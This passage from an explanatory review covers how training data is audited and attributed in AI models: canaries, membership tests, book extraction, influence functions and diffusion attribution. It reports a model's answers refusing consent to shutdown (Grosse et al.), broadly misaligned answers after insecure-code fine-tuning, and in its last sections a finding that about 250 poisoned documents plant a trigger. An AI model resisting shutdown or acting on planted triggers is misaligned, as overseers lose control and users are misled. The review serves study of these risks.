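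$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of strings. For $k = 10$, the rate is at most 1%. Whatever model the developer trained, only ten strings can be in its top ten, and if the model never encountered the real string, the newspaper's random choice had at most a 1% chance of being one of them. Nobody needs to retrain anything.

This works only if the string is meaningless enough that nobody quotes or discusses it. The method can't help with a book that is already in circulation, and a developer that strips hidden code from web pages would remove the string. A watermark spreads a similar random signal through the wording of the text. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected watermarks when 5% of the training text carried them, but few owners supply 5% of a pretraining corpus.

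### Testing a whole collection

A publisher with thousands of papers can add up many weak signals. Dataset inference tests whether a developer used any of a collection, without having to decide about each item. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, published a method in November that handles single documents, whole collections and lists of suspects. For a single document, it works like this:

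1. Split the document into chunks and combine several scores for each chunk, such as its loss and Min-K%. The weights come from documents whose status the auditor already knows.
2. Give each chunk a p-value $p_j$, roughly the share of chunks from known non-members that score at least as high.
3. Combine the $J$ chunks into one score, $T = \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \cot(\pi p_j)$.
4. Compare $T$ with the scores of $n$ other known non-members. If $r$ of them score at least as high, the document's p-value is $(1 + r)/(n + 1)$.

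The third step matters because a model may have retained only one passage of a long paper. A chunk with $p_j = 0.5$ adds nothing to the sum, while one with $p_j = 0.001$ adds about 318. If a paper has seven chunks with $p_j = 0.5$ and one with $p_j = 0.001$, its score is about 40, all of it from the single passage. A plain average of the p-values would be 0.44, which looks unremarkable.

On scientific papers in the pretraining data of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the method detected 15.6% of members at a 1% false alarm rate, while a test based on loss alone detected 4.2%. In the example of a million texts, the method would still flag 1,560 texts correctly and 9,900 wrongly. It was better at detecting collections. When half of the papers were members, it detected about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. But when it had to name individual papers and keep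 wrong names to at most 10% on average, it found fewer than a tenth of the members. Fine-tuning data was easier to detect than pretraining data. After a model had made two passes over a set of medical questions and answers, the method detected 53% of the records at a 1% false alarm rate.

Niu and colleagues prove that their error rates hold if the known non-members are statistically interchangeable with the disputed texts that the developer did not use. If they aren't, each error rate can rise by up to $\delta$, which measures how far the scores depart from interchangeability. Stating this assumption only partly answers Zhang and colleagues, because an outsider can't directly measure $\delta$. The assumption can fail in practice. In one condition on the medical data, a comparison set with too many long answers pushed the share of wrong names above the 10% limit. Their test on books again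 used older books as members and books from 2023 as non-members.

A control model can expose some of these problems. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the test on a model with entirely different training data and counts only the accuracy above what the test achieves on that model. The experiment used models for tables of data, but an auditor could do the same with text. This would catch a difference in dates, but it would catch the Harry Potter effect only if the control model had been trained on the same reviews and fan pages.

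### Recovering the text itself

If a model can reproduce a long, distinctive passage, that output becomes the main evidence that the text was used in training, rather than a low loss. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false alarm rate of this test as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. A page of a novel has so many plausible continuations that the rate is practically zero.

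One doesn't even need to generate the passage. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability of the exact next 50:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Even if the model gave every token a probability of 90%, the product of those probabilities, $p_z$, would be only 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if $p_z$ was at least 0.1%. To check for false alarms, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage in one such novel reached a trillionth of that threshold.

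They tested 200 books on 14 open-weight models, and most models had memorised little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. Passages it would reproduce at least once in 100 attempts covered 91% of the first Harry Potter novel, and it had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers suing Meta, the figure was 0.4%. The model had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages, so an average over the whole corpus would hide these differences.

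Commercial models can reproduce books too. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes tests from August and September 2025 that recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words. They used different settings for different models, so these figures can't be used to rank the models. For most books, they recovered 10% or less. They recovered nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs.

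Extracting a text from a model shows that the text was in the training data, but not where the developer got it. Phi 4's developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still complete some passages from one such book. These passages were quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, which appear all over the web.

Failing to extract a text also does little to show that it wasn't used in training. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training texts that LiRA had correctly identified. The easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Their model was small and had seen each text only once. Most texts in a large corpus may also be seen only once, so extraction probably misses the great majority of training texts.

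### Feedback and private documents

Reinforcement learning leaves even less text to recover, because it changes how a model tends to answer more than which sentences it remembers. This matters to companies that upload private documents to an AI service whose provider promises not to train on them. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, propose planting a habit instead of a string. The auditor puts a rare marker in some documents and gives good ratings to answers that contain an odd pattern, such as a particular run of emoji. If the provider trains on the documents together with the ratings, the model should become slightly more likely to produce the pattern $m$ when it sees the marker:

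$$s = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(m \mid \text{document with marker}) - \log p(m \mid \text{same document without it})\right]$$

They trained 100 small models on a question-answering task, half with the documents and half without, and planted the habit in 1% of the examples. The test caught 67% of the violations at a 10% false alarm rate, with an uncertainty range of 33% to 77%. Random text strings did hardly better than chance. The effect was weak, with $s$ at about 0.08, which makes the pattern only about 8% more likely. The effect disappeared when the planted share fell below 0.1%.

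Chen and colleagues set the alarm threshold using models they knew had followed the rules. A customer doesn't have such models, but could perhaps choose the pairing of marker and pattern at random and compare it with the pairings not chosen, as with canary strings. They did not test this approach.

### When the model wrote the text

A model also gives high probability to its own output, so a test can mistake something the model wrote for something it was trained on. *MGI* (2026) finds this error throughout existing membership tests for image generators. Methods for identifying generated images often make the opposite mistake and label real training images as generated. The study's solution compares signals from two components of an image generator, so it can't be applied directly to language models. The same confusion seems likely with text, since the usual tests rely on the same kind of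 signal. If an author drafted a disputed article with the model's help, the high probability the model gives the article would be poor evidence that it was used in training, though an earlier dated copy would help.

### Proof from the developer

No test of a model's behaviour can show that a developer did *not* use a text, since a text may leave no measurable trace. Only the developer's records could show that, and cryptography offers a way to check them without publishing the data. Before training, the developer would hash every document, then hash the hashes in pairs until one short code remained, and publish that code. Changing any document later would change the code. To prove that a document was among those hashed, the developer would reveal only the other hashes needed to recompute the code from it, about 32 for a corpus of 3.2 billion documents. If the document hashes were sorted,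 the developer could prove that a document was not among them by revealing the two neighbouring hashes that its own hash would fall between.

However, the code proves only what was on the list, and the developer could have trained on something else. To check that the model was trained on the listed texts, an auditor needs training logs and saved copies of the weights, which make it possible to rerun randomly chosen stretches of training and compare the results. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs, could in principle replace the auditor, but producing one for a large model's full training run would take vastly more computation than the training itself. Hashes also miss near-copies, so even if a text is not on the list, a nearly identical one could be.

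## Which training examples produced a given behaviour?

Proof that a developer trained on a text doesn't show that the text changed the model. The exact test is to retrain the model without the text, but doing this for each document in a corpus of three billion would take three billion training runs. Training data attribution tries to predict the results of those runs.

### The influence function

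An influence function makes this prediction from the slopes and curvature of the loss around the finished model. It comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Suppose training has found the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples. At a minimum, the gradients of the examples cancel:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla \ell(z_i, \theta^*) = 0$$

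Removing example $z$ takes its gradient out of the sum, so the rest no longer cancel and the minimum moves by some amount $\delta$. For a small move, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. The new minimum is where this change makes up for the missing gradient:

$$H\delta - \frac{1}{n}\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*) \approx 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

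The formula in effect divides by the curvature, because in a direction where the loss curves gently, the weights have to move further before the gradients cancel again. If $f$ measures a behaviour, such as the log probability of a particular answer, removing $z$ changes it by about

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} \delta = \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z,\theta^*)$$

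Many papers report the effect of adding an example instead, which reverses the sign.

For example, a model with a single weight $\theta$ might estimate the mean of 2, 4 and 9. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$, the best weight is 5. The gradient for the number 9 is $5 - 9 = -4$ and the curvature is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 9 shifts the weight by $-4/3$, or −1.33. The actual shift is −2, because the mean of 2 and 4 is 3. The formula underestimates the shift because it uses the curvature with the 9 still included. The gap shrinks as the dataset grows. With 300 numbers whose mean is 5, removing a 9 would shift the mean by −0.01338, and the formula would give −0.01333.

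Influence functions are harder to apply to neural networks. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well. The loss therefore has zero or negative curvature in some directions, and dividing by that curvature gives meaningless results.

### Scaling up to 52 billion weights

The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries, far too many to store. Grosse, Bae and colleagues nevertheless estimated influence in a model of that size in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The largest model for which this had been done before had 300 million weights.

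They first replaced $H$ with $G + \lambda I$. The matrix $G$ approximates the curvature and is never negative, and the constant $\lambda$ adds a little curvature in every direction, so the sum can always be inverted. The replacement also changes what the formula estimates. It now estimates the effect of training the finished model slightly on the example while penalising it for moving away from its current weights and outputs, which differs from the effect of training from scratch without the example.

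They then approximated $G$ with a method called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two small matrices:

$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S$$

$A$ describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and $S$ does the same for the gradients at its outputs. $\otimes$ means that every entry of one matrix multiplies every entry of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, but $A$ and $S$ have only a million each. Unlike plain K-FAC, EK-FAC then corrects the strength of the curvature along each of the resulting directions, which takes another million numbers.

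The method divides the gradient of the behaviour by the curvature once, then multiplies the result by the gradient of each training sequence. Computing those gradients for the whole corpus would take as much compute as pretraining. Grosse and colleagues sometimes used a word search to narrow the corpus to 10,000 candidates, but this misses influential texts that share few words with the answer. In other experiments they compressed the gradients of many questions so that one pass over the training text covered them all. They scanned at least 10 million sequences this way, which was still a fraction of the corpus.

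Grosse and colleagues looked for the training texts that made a model more likely to refuse consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts shared little more than phrases with the model's answer. One was about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". In the 52-billion-weight model, the top texts were related to the answer by theme. The most influential was a science fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man close to dying of thirst in the desert. The researchers take this as a sign that the model imitates such stories rather than planning for its own survival.

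No single text accounted for an answer. Grosse and colleagues rarely found an influence above 0.1, the level at which an extra copy of a text would make the whole answer about 10% more probable. Word order mattered more than they expected. A text influenced an answer only if words related to the prompt came before words related to the answer. A text that names George Washington before calling him the first president would therefore have little influence on the answer to a prompt that asks who the first president was.

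These results apply to pretrained models. Many of the answers studied came from an assistant that was larger and had been post-trained, so the influential texts may explain why a response was possible, but not why the assistant gave it rather than another.

### Compressing gradients and avoiding the Hessian

Storing full gradients is impractical. For a model with eight billion weights, one gradient takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so the gradients of five million documents would take 80 petabytes. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a random projection to compress each gradient into a few thousand randomly weighted sums of its entries. The projection roughly preserves the dot product between two gradients, which is the quantity required for attribution. With 4,096 sums per document, the five million gradients would take about 41 gigabytes.

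TrackStar (Chang et al., 2025) applies this approach to pretraining data. It estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together. It then scales every corrected gradient to the same length, because otherwise a few documents with unusually large gradients would rank highest for almost any question.

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) measure an answer's effect on the training texts instead of the reverse. They train the model slightly towards an answer it has written, then slightly away from it, and measure how the loss on each training text changes. The influence formula suggests why this can work. Because the Hessian is symmetric, a training text's effect on the answer equals the answer's effect on the training text, apart from a constant factor.

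Bayesian influence functions, which Kreer and colleagues (2026) developed, avoid inverting the Hessian. They sample many slightly different versions of the weights around the trained model, favouring versions with a low loss, and measure whether the loss on a training example rises and falls together with the behaviour:

$$\Delta f_{\text{removal}} \approx \text{Cov}\left(\ell(z,\theta),\, f(\theta)\right)$$

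If the sampled models that do worse on a document also give the answer a lower probability, the document probably supports the answer. For the mean of 2, 4 and 9, the method gives the same −1.33 as the classical formula. However, every candidate document must be run through every sampled model. With 100 sampled models and five million documents, that is 500 million evaluations, so the method is easier to use on a fine-tuning set than on a pretraining corpus.

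### Learning from actual retraining

A datamodel takes the opposite approach and learns from real training runs. Researchers train many models on random subsets $S$ of the data, record the behaviour of each, and fit a linear formula:

$$\hat{f}(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} \tau_i$$

If an answer's log probability averages −2.0 in models trained with a document and −2.3 in otherwise similar models trained without it, the document's coefficient $\tau_i$ is about 0.3. Datamodels need no assumptions about curvature, but they require too many training runs to be practical for large language models.

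Researchers usually use the same kind of experiment to test methods that need less computation. They remove random sets of training examples, retrain the model without each set, and calculate the rank correlation between the actual results and the method's predictions. This correlation is called the linear datamodeling score. A perfect ordering scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. Because only the order counts, a method can score 1 even if every prediction is ten times too small.

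Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, obtained far better scores than earlier methods by differentiating through the training process itself. They give every training example a weight of 1 and calculate how the final behaviour would change with each weight. Their program works backwards from the last training step to the first, and at each step it calculates two things:

- how the examples in that step's batch affected the final behaviour through that step;
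- how the final behaviour depended on the state of the model before that step.

A two-step training run shows why the order of the data matters. $\theta$ starts at 0, and each step moves it halfway towards the current number. A 4 moves $\theta$ from 0 to 2, and then a 10 moves it from 2 to 6. The 10 contributed 4. The 4 originally contributed 2, but the second step halved that to 1. MAGIC would correctly predict a final value of exactly 5 without the 4 and exactly 2 without the 10. For removing both numbers, it would predict 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, but the true value is 0. The prediction adds up separate effects, so it becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

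Tests on real networks followed this pattern. When researchers removed a random 1% of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a small language model fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing and their predictions had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's scores fell when the researchers removed 20% of the data.

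MAGIC needs a separate calculation for each behaviour, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that this one calculation then predicts the effect of removing any set of examples. MAGIC is fast for a single behaviour in a small model, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer in one comparison. But the computation they need hardly grows with the number of behaviours, while MAGIC's grows in proportion. MAGIC needs too much computation to be run on a frontier model's pretraining.

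The method also requires smooth training, meaning that slightly changing an example's weight only slightly changes the result. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, so Ilyas and Engstrom often trained normally for the first few hundred steps and traced only the data used after that. This leaves the influence of the earliest data unmeasured. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also found that the validity of the attributions depended on the training recipe.

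### Does attribution beat a word search?

Even the linear datamodeling score can take hundreds of training runs to compute, so the benchmark *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tests attribution methods on practical tasks. The methods have to select useful training data, find toxic examples, and trace facts to the documents that support them. No method was best at every task. On some tasks, simple alternatives, such as using a language model to classify each document, did as well as attribution or better.

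The toxicity task shows how a test's design can make a method look better than it is. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Attribution methods did much worse at finding them when the harmless examples included polite refusals of toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in topic and style but teach the opposite behaviour. A developer who relied on such a method could delete these refusals, which help make the model safe.

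In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring examples are the relevant ones. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that had a certain property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun like "himself". They used only the test questions that the model trained on the full data got right and the other model got wrong. The removed sentences, as a group, had made the difference on these questions, so a good method should rank them highly.

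The results depended strongly on the property. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples had the property. For reflexive pronouns the figure was only 30%, while BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, reached 100%. Word search is probably easy here because the relevant sentences all contain one of a few pronouns. Many of the other examples that attribution ranked highly were more loosely related. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself".

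Facts were hardest to trace. In one test on Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned only one. About 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

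K-FAC was the most consistent attribution method, and comparing gradients without correcting for curvature was the worst. BM25 also did poorly on facts, but the set-up put it at a disadvantage because the ranking compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one, which cancelled out the words they shared. BM25 improved considerably when the query was the correct sentence alone. In Chang and colleagues' earlier work, it had beaten TrackStar at finding documents that state a fact.

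However, as with OLMoTrace's matches, a document that states a fact may not have changed the model. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the supporting sentences for facts their Wikipedia model had learned, accuracy on well-documented facts fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. A word search is therefore a better first step for checking a claim, because it takes little compute and returns readable evidence. Attribution is more useful when the training examples that caused a behaviour may not resemble the output.

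### Where Olmo 3's social reasoning came from

Scores for single documents are noisy, but averaging over many similar documents can reveal a pattern. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* to study which kinds of text support social reasoning in the seven-billion-weight Olmo 3. They sorted its pretraining data into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and sampled about 10,000 documents from each group. They used TrackStar to estimate how much each document influenced the model's answers on four tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge covers scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU cover knowledge of social science and of technical subjects.

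Across the 576 groups, SocialIQA's pattern of influence correlated at most 0.22 with any other test's, while the other three were much more alike. Those three were influenced mostly by documentation and technical text, even the test of social science knowledge. SocialIQA was influenced mostly by literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer pages. Its most influential group, which combined the topic of literature with the format of customer support, scored 16 standard deviations above the average for SocialIQA but had a strongly negative influence on both MMLU tests. Ai2 adds that dialogue and interpersonal writing also had more influence on scientific reasoning than on factual knowledge.

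The sample contains about as many documents from a rare group as from a common one, so these scores show the average influence of a document in each group, not the group's total influence. A group with modest scores but a hundred times as many documents could have had more influence overall.

Retraining a model of this size for each topic would have taken too much compute, so Matlin and colleagues tested their map with unlearning. For each of the 24 topics, they trained the model to forget the documents with the most influence on a test, and separately to forget random documents from the same topic. On SocialIQA, forgetting the influential documents did clearly more damage. Evidence of this difference was weak on the test of technical knowledge and absent on the test of social science knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the influential documents typically did slightly less damage than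 forgetting random ones. The results therefore support the map for one of the four tests, although that test was the study's main focus.

Unlearning is also an imperfect substitute for removing data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that suppressed behaviour can return after training on unrelated facts, and that unlearning can damage neighbouring knowledge. A drop in the SocialIQA score could partly reflect such side effects, though the comparison with random documents from the same topic makes this less likely. Matlin and colleagues also found that targeted forgetting had selective effects in two other open models with different training data, but the maps differed, so developers can't assume that a map for Olmo 3 applies to their own model.

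The whole study took about 37,000 hours of computing on high-end processors, even though it scored less than half a percent of the corpus.

### Fragile estimates and random training runs

Several studies have found that influence functions predict the results of retraining deep networks poorly. Grosse and colleagues accept this but argue, following work by Bae and colleagues in 2022, that the estimates do match a well-defined quantity, the effect of slightly adjusting the finished model. When they tested EK-FAC against that narrower target, it was about as accurate as a much slower standard method. But this leaves open which training examples produced a behaviour. If an example helped a circuit form early in training, small adjustments to the finished model may not reveal it, and Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss such effects.

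Randomness makes even the original question ambiguous. Two runs on identical data can produce different models, because developers start from random weights and shuffle the data. Ilyas and Engstrom split the error of any prediction accordingly:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{f} - f)^2\right] = \left(\hat{f} - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(f)$$

A better method can reduce the first term, but the second comes from randomness unrelated to the data. MAGIC removes the second term by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data. It predicts what would have happened to this particular model, which is usually what an investigator wants to know. Someone who plans to train a new model needs the average over many runs instead.

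An average can still miss an important effect. Suppose every model trained with a document scores 80% on a safety test, while half the models trained without it score 60% and the other half score 100%. The average is 80% either way, so a method that predicts averages would assign the document no influence, even though including it makes the result of training much more predictable. Distributional attribution, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead measures how the data changes the whole spread of possible results.

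Different methods can also give different answers about the same model. According to *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026), someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim and leave out negative results from the other methods. So in a dispute over payment for training data, both sides would need to agree on the method before seeing the results.

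### Removing examples or rewriting them

If attribution finds the right examples, removing them should change the model more than removing random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four open models with one to seven billion weights. They wanted to change how often the models decline to answer unanswerable questions, such as when artificial intelligence will take over the world. They ranked the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, took the top and bottom 2.5%, and retrained the models with those examples either deleted or counted twice.

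Both changes had small, inconsistent effects, which were often no better than those of changing random examples and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Luo and colleagues then kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers. New answers saying that the question couldn't be answered made the models decline more often, while new answers that attempted a response made them decline less often. Rewriting the selected examples worked much better than rewriting random ones.

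They found a similar pattern when they tried to change how a model responds to harmful requests. On a safety test called HarmBench, where higher scores are better, the original model scored 0.841. After they deleted the examples that supposedly supported refusal, it scored 0.825, slightly better than after deleting random examples (0.806). Rewriting the same examples to comply with harmful requests lowered the score to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. But on another test, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage as rewriting the selected ones. Rewriting examples to strengthen refusal also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

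These results show that the rankings can identify good places to intervene. They don't support the claim that the rankings predict what removal would do, because the influence formula estimates the effect of slightly changing an example's weight, not of giving it a new answer. Deletion may have done so little because many other examples also teach the model to decline. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports similarly disappointing results from other ways of choosing what to delete, including probes and a language model that read every example.

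Deletion can work, as Chen, Luo and Pan's experiments on induction heads showed. But their models were small, and they measured a specific component during pretraining, whereas the fine-tuning studies tried to change broad habits in models that had finished pretraining. Some researchers also trace examples to an internal concept instead of an output, as in Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution*.

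### Models built to be traceable

Because tracing a finished model is difficult, some developers plan for it before training. The simplest step is to keep better records. *OriginBlame* (2026) tracks which source and author each training record came from, much as programmers look up who last changed a line of code. This makes it easy to find one author's text, but not to remove what the model learned from it. In a small test with three authors, the records helped to select text that the model had memorised. Some of that text could still be extracted after unlearning, because the knowledge had spread beyond those records.

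DebugLM trains the model to tag its answers with the datasets they came from, so a developer who sees a bad answer would know which dataset to inspect first. However, the tag is another prediction by the model. If a model has learned that medical answers usually carry the tag of a medical dataset, it may attach that tag even to an answer it learned from ordinary web pages. Developers could check whether a tag was right only by removing the dataset and retraining the model.

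Prototype models build training examples into the calculation instead. They store the internal representations $p_k$ of selected examples, compare each new input's representation $h$ with them, and add up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, \text{sim}(h, p_k)$$

If an input has a similarity of 0.9 to an example with weight 2, and 0.2 to an example with weight 1, the score is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2. The first example contributes exactly 90% of the score, and calculating this doesn't require estimating curvature. However, the attribution is exact only for the last step. The layers that turned the input into $h$ learned from the entire training set, including texts that are not among the prototypes, so explaining why the input is similar to these two examples requires solving the original attribution problem.

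## How much can a small part of the training data matter?

How much a small part of the training data matters depends a lot on whether the rest teaches the same thing, teaches the opposite, or contains nothing relevant. Researchers can remove everything by one artist from an image generator's training set and get almost the same picture, yet about 250 documents can plant a hidden trigger in a language model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens.

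### Pictures that no single source accounts for

The best evidence that single items matter little comes from image generators. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. They asked how a picture would have looked if any one item had been missing from the training set.

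To avoid retraining a model for every item, researchers built models out of parts that they could switch off. Each part is a complete diffusion model trained on its own selection of the data, and the ensemble averages the parts' predictions at every step. Switching off every part that trained on an image removes all of that image's influence. With four parts, for example, six images can each go to a different pair: A to parts 1 and 2, B to 1 and 3, C to 1 and 4, D to 2 and 3, E to 2 and 4, and F to 3 and 4. Switching off parts 1 and 2 removes A's influence and leaves parts 3 and 4, which together trained on the other five images.

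The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), an earlier version of the work, mostly used 22 parts, which is enough to separate up to 705,432 items.

After each removal, the researchers generate the picture again from the same noise. The counterfactual radius is the largest change that any removal causes:

$$\text{CR}(y) = \max_i\; d(y,\, y_{-i})$$

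Here $y$ is the original picture, $y_{-i}$ is the picture without item $i$, and $d$ measures how different they are. If three removals change a picture by 2, 5 and 3, its radius is 5.

Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven public collections. The average radius shrank as the training set grew, which they call attribution decay. It roughly followed an inverse power law, meaning that every tenfold increase in data shrinks the radius by about the same factor. The power law fit well when they measured differences in pixels ($R^2 = 0.85$) and less well when they measured differences in content (0.59). The radius also shrank with more data when they treated all photographs of one person, or all works by one artist, as a single item.

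One image is a smaller share of a larger collection, but that doesn't explain the whole result. The researchers kept the share constant by dividing a collection of handwritten digits into 96 groups and removing one group at a time. A group contained two or three images when the training set had 256, and about 85 when it had 8,192. Removing 85 images from the large set changed the pictures less than removing two or three from the small one, apparently because the remaining images taught the model most of what the missing ones would have.

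Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models, and the radius shrank again, so the unusual design doesn't seem to be responsible either. They trained one model on a full set of 256 digits, one on a full set of 1,024, and one for each way of leaving a single image out of either set. These sets are tiny, however, so the results for large collections come from the ensembles.

Removing one image can still change a picture slightly. In an experiment with pure black-and-white digits, only 14 of 3,731 generated pictures stayed identical whichever training image the researchers removed. Commercial generators can train on about a billion images, some 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble. The trend suggests that single images matter even less to these generators, but Dai and Gifford point out an exception for the roughly one in a million pictures that reproduce a training image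 almost exactly.

Resemblance to a training artwork was less reliable evidence of its influence when the training set was larger. For one picture from a model trained on 1,336 artworks, the closest match was a fifteenth-century painting by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's work changed the picture substantially. For a picture from a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the closest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the picture largely unchanged.

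### What this means for artists

Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* reported that removing an artist's work from the training data would not change an output, even one that looks exactly like that work. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gave the example of a model that could still produce something like a Picasso if all of Picasso's work were removed.

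Paul Melcher, a specialist in image licensing, objects on the trade site Kaptur that a model can't produce a recognisable copy of a particular painting without information about it. Removing a file leaves the reproductions, crops and descriptions of the same work elsewhere in the training set. Dai similarly says in an interview with Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that parodies and glimpses of David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* might be enough for a model to imitate it. So removing the files listed under an artist's name, as the experiments did, doesn't remove all of the artist's influence.

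Dai and Gifford also suggest that when an output can't be attributed to particular training data, this "ostensibly" refutes access, which a copyright owner has to establish. That seems wrong, because a work can be in the training data without influencing a given output. Yavuz notes that the company could still be liable for the training itself. Dai adds that the model wouldn't exist if every artist withdrew their work at once. Artists can therefore have a strong claim as a group even when none of them can show an effect on a particular picture.

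Gifford argues in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that companies should use the new method to show that their outputs don't derive from individual people or works. They could generate pictures repeatedly and keep only those with a small radius. Melcher objects to presenting untraceable pictures as a form of compliance. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, expects courts will need other ways to assess copying.

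Nobody has yet tested attribution decay in large language models. Dai and Gifford suspect that it happens because training sets repeat the important features many times, in which case it should affect other kinds of model too. Removing duplicates might then make outputs easier to attribute. When Sindlinger and colleagues deleted the sentences supporting well-documented facts, accuracy fell only slightly. This fits the explanation, but the result came from a small model and a different kind of test.

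### Small additions with large effects

Data poisoning means deliberately adding training examples to change how a model behaves. In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the poison was a far smaller share of its data, about 0.00016% of the tokens. Earlier studies usually assumed that an attacker controls a certain percentage of the training set, which would make large models harder to poison. The trigger only made the models write gibberish, and more complicated behaviour might take more documents.

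Larger models may be more vulnerable to data poisoning. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data faster than smaller ones.

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change behaviour far outside it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. This broad misalignment did not appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. That code was equally insecure, so the difference probably came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. The 6,000 examples are tiny in number compared with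 GPT-4o's pretraining data, but they made up the whole fine-tuning set, and they all implied the same thing about the assistant.

Text about AI can have a similar effect during pretraining. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, and varied only the text about AI. They then gave the models multiple-choice questions about situations such as deceiving people or seeking power:

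| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% |
| Filtered out | 31% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

Extra documents about well-behaved AI made up about 1% of one model's training data. After the same post-training, that model chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without them. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of the benefit.

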